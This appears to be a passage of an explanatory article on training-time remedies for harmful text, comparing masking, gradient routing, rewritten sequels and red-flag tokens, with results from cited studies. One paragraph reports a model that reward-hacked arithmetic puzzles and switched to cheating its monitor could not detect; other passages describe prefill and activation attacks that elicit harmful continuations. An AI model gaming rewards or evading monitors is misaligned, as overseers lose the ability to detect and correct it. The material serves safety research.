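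To test the effect of missed labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for harmful text. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model's loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This share stayed between 0.5% and 2% when they left up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. If they had filtered out only the labelled text, the share would have been 100% by definition. They also found that with all masking turned off, gradients from Spanish text mostly updated the reserved parameters, as absorption predicts.

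Another experiment tested SGTM on biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. For any given level of general knowledge, SGTM removed more biology knowledge than filtering out biology articles did, and more than a stricter filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the knowledge after either SGTM or strict filtering, compared with 13 million after RMU. SGTM reduced training efficiency on general knowledge by 5% or 6%.

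In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) routed four specialist subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, into separate modules and tested models with up to 5 billion parameters. They measured the knowledge left after deletion as the fraction of ordinary training that an unmodified model needs to reach the same loss. When they labelled only half of the training data, this fraction was 0.60 for their method and 0.85 for filtering, so neither came close to removing the knowledge. They think absorption explains their method's advantage but say they have not tested this directly.

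In most of these tests, the labeller missed the same kind of text that it caught. Unlabelled Spanish looks like labelled Spanish, so the reserved parameters can easily pick it up. But "He'll be back next week" looks like friendly banter unless the model takes the preceding insult into account, and the disposable neurons might respond to it less strongly. Cloud and colleagues chose which tokens to route without considering the neighbouring tokens, but they expect that some problems will need rules that consider them.

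The most encouraging result for mockery comes from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which applied the method to a model that learned to cheat on arithmetic puzzles during reinforcement learning. The researchers' monitor could detect only one of three ways of cheating. When they penalised the cheating it detected, the model switched to another way and cheated in about 26% of its attempts. When they instead routed the detected cases into disposable parameters and deleted those, cheating of every kind fell nearly to zero. However, this doesn't clearly demonstrate absorption, because without a penalty the model had little reason to start cheating in undetected ways.

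Timing matters as much here as it does for masking. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tested SGTM's update rule on an already pretrained model. After deletion, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, because the rule doesn't remove knowledge already stored in the other parameters.

Deleting the parameters probably makes the model less able to recognise harmful text, since the features that help it continue an insult also help it understand one. The developer can avoid this by keeping both versions, so that the full model could moderate a forum while the reduced one chats with the public. Roland and colleagues' modules allow this from a single training run. But a user can still supply harmful text in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is.

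### Rewriting the text after a harmful passage

A developer can directly choose what the model learns to write after a harmful passage by rewriting the text that follows it. The developer keeps the insult in the document with its loss masked, replaces the jeer with new text, such as a rebuke, a correction or a change of subject, and applies the ordinary loss to that text.

Rewriting has an advantage over extending the mask because the developer doesn't have to tell jeers from helpful replies. In the earlier example, where the labeller catches nine insults in ten, masking only the hostile replies to the caught insults lowered the ideal rate of hostile replies from 60% to 13%. If the developer instead replaces every reply to those insults with a harmless one, only the replies to the missed insults can be hostile, and the rate falls to 6%.

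The developer has to replace the text that originally followed the passage, because if the jeer stays in the document after an inserted rebuke, the loss trains the model to resume the mockery. The safest course is to end the document after the new text or mask everything that follows it. False alarms also do more harm here than under masking. If the labeller flags "Don't call a beginner an idiot" and a program writes a rebuke after it, the model learns to scold people who object to insults.

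Safety researchers reached the same idea by studying chat models that refuse harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. When they supplied the start of a harmful response for the model to continue, the share of harmful outputs rose from near zero to over 50% as that start got longer. They point out that people writing training examples don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. A model that always refuses in its first words also never gets feedback on what it would do later in the response.

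They also tried the reverse, starting an untuned model's response with a refusal. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but only 2.1% when its response began "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had evidently taught these models to continue a refusal as well as a harmful answer. This suggests that the rewritten text after a harmful passage mostly needs to teach the model how to begin a safe reply, since what it learned in pretraining may be enough to finish it.

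Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that start harmful and then turn into refusals. This extended the effect of safety training further into the response and often made the models harder to exploit. The examples have the same structure as a masked passage followed by rewritten text, if the loss omits the harmful opening.

A later test suggests that such training helps but doesn't fully generalise to longer passages. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B chat model already trained to refuse partway through a response, apparently by Qi and colleagues' method. Given the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer, it refused to continue between 47% and 61% of the time across four sets of harmful requests, compared with at most 1.3% for the original model. On harmless questions, it refused about as often as the original did. Refusals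 became less common as the harmful opening grew longer, so Zhang and colleagues argue that the training only moves the point of failure further into the response. They counted a refusal only if a stock phrase such as "I cannot" appeared in the next 50 tokens, so a polite change of subject would have counted as a failure.

Zhang and colleagues also found that recognising harm doesn't prevent a model from continuing it. When they inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn in the middle of a response, a simple classifier could use the hidden states there to tell harmful responses from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy. Yet the same models kept writing the harmful responses if nothing interrupted them. When they continued from the inserted tokens, they often refused. With the tokens inserted, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused over 95% of the time after 500 harmful tokens,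 compared with under 25% after only 100 without them. These models lacked the habit of acting on what they had recognised, which a rewritten sequel trains.

The more closely a rewritten sequel responds to the harmful passage, the more it teaches the model about that passage. If every sequel is the same stock refusal, the model only has to detect that something harmful has occurred. A correction that explains which step of a recipe would poison the reader trains the model to understand the recipe. Writing varied replies takes more computation. In the earlier invented corpus, with 500 flagged spans per million tokens, a new 20-token sequel for each span would make up 1% of the text. For a corpus the size of Dolma, that would be 30 billion generated tokens.

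### Training a model to raise a red flag

Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, taught chat models to signal harm without changing what they write afterwards. They set aside a token as a red flag and inserted it at a random point in each harmful response. The training loss has three parts:

- a cross-entropy loss that trains the model to predict the flag at the positions leading up to the insertion point;
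- a KL term on the harmful text after the flag, which keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model reading the same text without the flag;
- a KL term that does the same on harmless conversations.

Ordinary training on the harmful text would make the model more likely to continue it. The KL term trains the model only to match the original model's predictions on that text, so the harmful continuation becomes neither much more nor much less likely. STAR-DSS uses a similar KL term, but here the model has already signalled that something is wrong.

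For half of the examples, Xhonneux and colleagues also blocked attention from the text after the flag to the harmful text before it. The model still had to match the predictions of an original model that could attend to everything, so it had to store information about the harmful text in the flag. Blocking attention to a passage therefore doesn't remove its influence if later tokens can still attend to a token that attended to the passage.

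They tested three small chat models, including Llama-3.2-3B, on 159 harmful prompts. A defence succeeded if the model refused or gave the flag a probability above a threshold, which was 0.1% for two models and 1% for the third. By this measure, the method stopped nearly all attacks that started the response for the model or sampled up to 16 responses to find a harmful one. The models kept almost all of their general ability. Llama's flag also stayed reliable in conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens, although training had used only single exchanges. An attack that disables refusals by altering the model's activations defeated the method on the other two models.

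The model will rarely write a flag that has a probability of only 0.1%, so a separate program has to monitor that probability and stop the output. The method therefore suits developers who run the model themselves, since anyone with the weights can ignore the flag. Of the remedies considered here, it trains recognition most directly, because the model has to identify harmful text as it appears. Without the monitoring program, however, the model's tendency to continue harmful text would be largely unchanged.

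### What each model would write after the insult

Suppose a user gives each model the first two posts of the baking thread and asks for the next one. During training, the labeller caught the insult but missed the jeer. The predictions below follow from how each remedy works and are not measurements.

| Remedy | Likely next post | Recognition of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Masking alone | The jeer, about as often as in the text left in the loss | Good |
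| Stopped gradients | The jeer, almost as often | Probably slightly worse |
| Blocked attention | Uncertain, because the model learned the jeer as a reply to the photograph | About as poor as after deleting the insult |
| Routing, then deletion | Baking advice if the disposable neurons absorbed the mockery, and the jeer if they did not | Worse, unless the developer keeps the full model |
| Rewritten sequel | "That's unkind. Try a longer proof and a hotter oven." | Good if the sequels respond to the passage |
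| Red flag | A strong signal for the flag, then whatever the original model would have written | Good |

The order would change for the restricted poison in the earlier example, where the labeller masks the name but misses the explanation of how to get it. Stopping gradients would let the model learn the explanation and connect it with the name. Blocking attention would hide the name but still teach the explanation, which a user might get by asking a different question. Routing could work well because the explanation, unlike mockery, probably shares much of its vocabulary with the flagged text. Rewriting the text that follows would replace the explanation before the model saw it, so the model could learn it only from another document. A red flag would help only while the developer controlled the output, since the KL term preserves whatever the original model knew about the poison.
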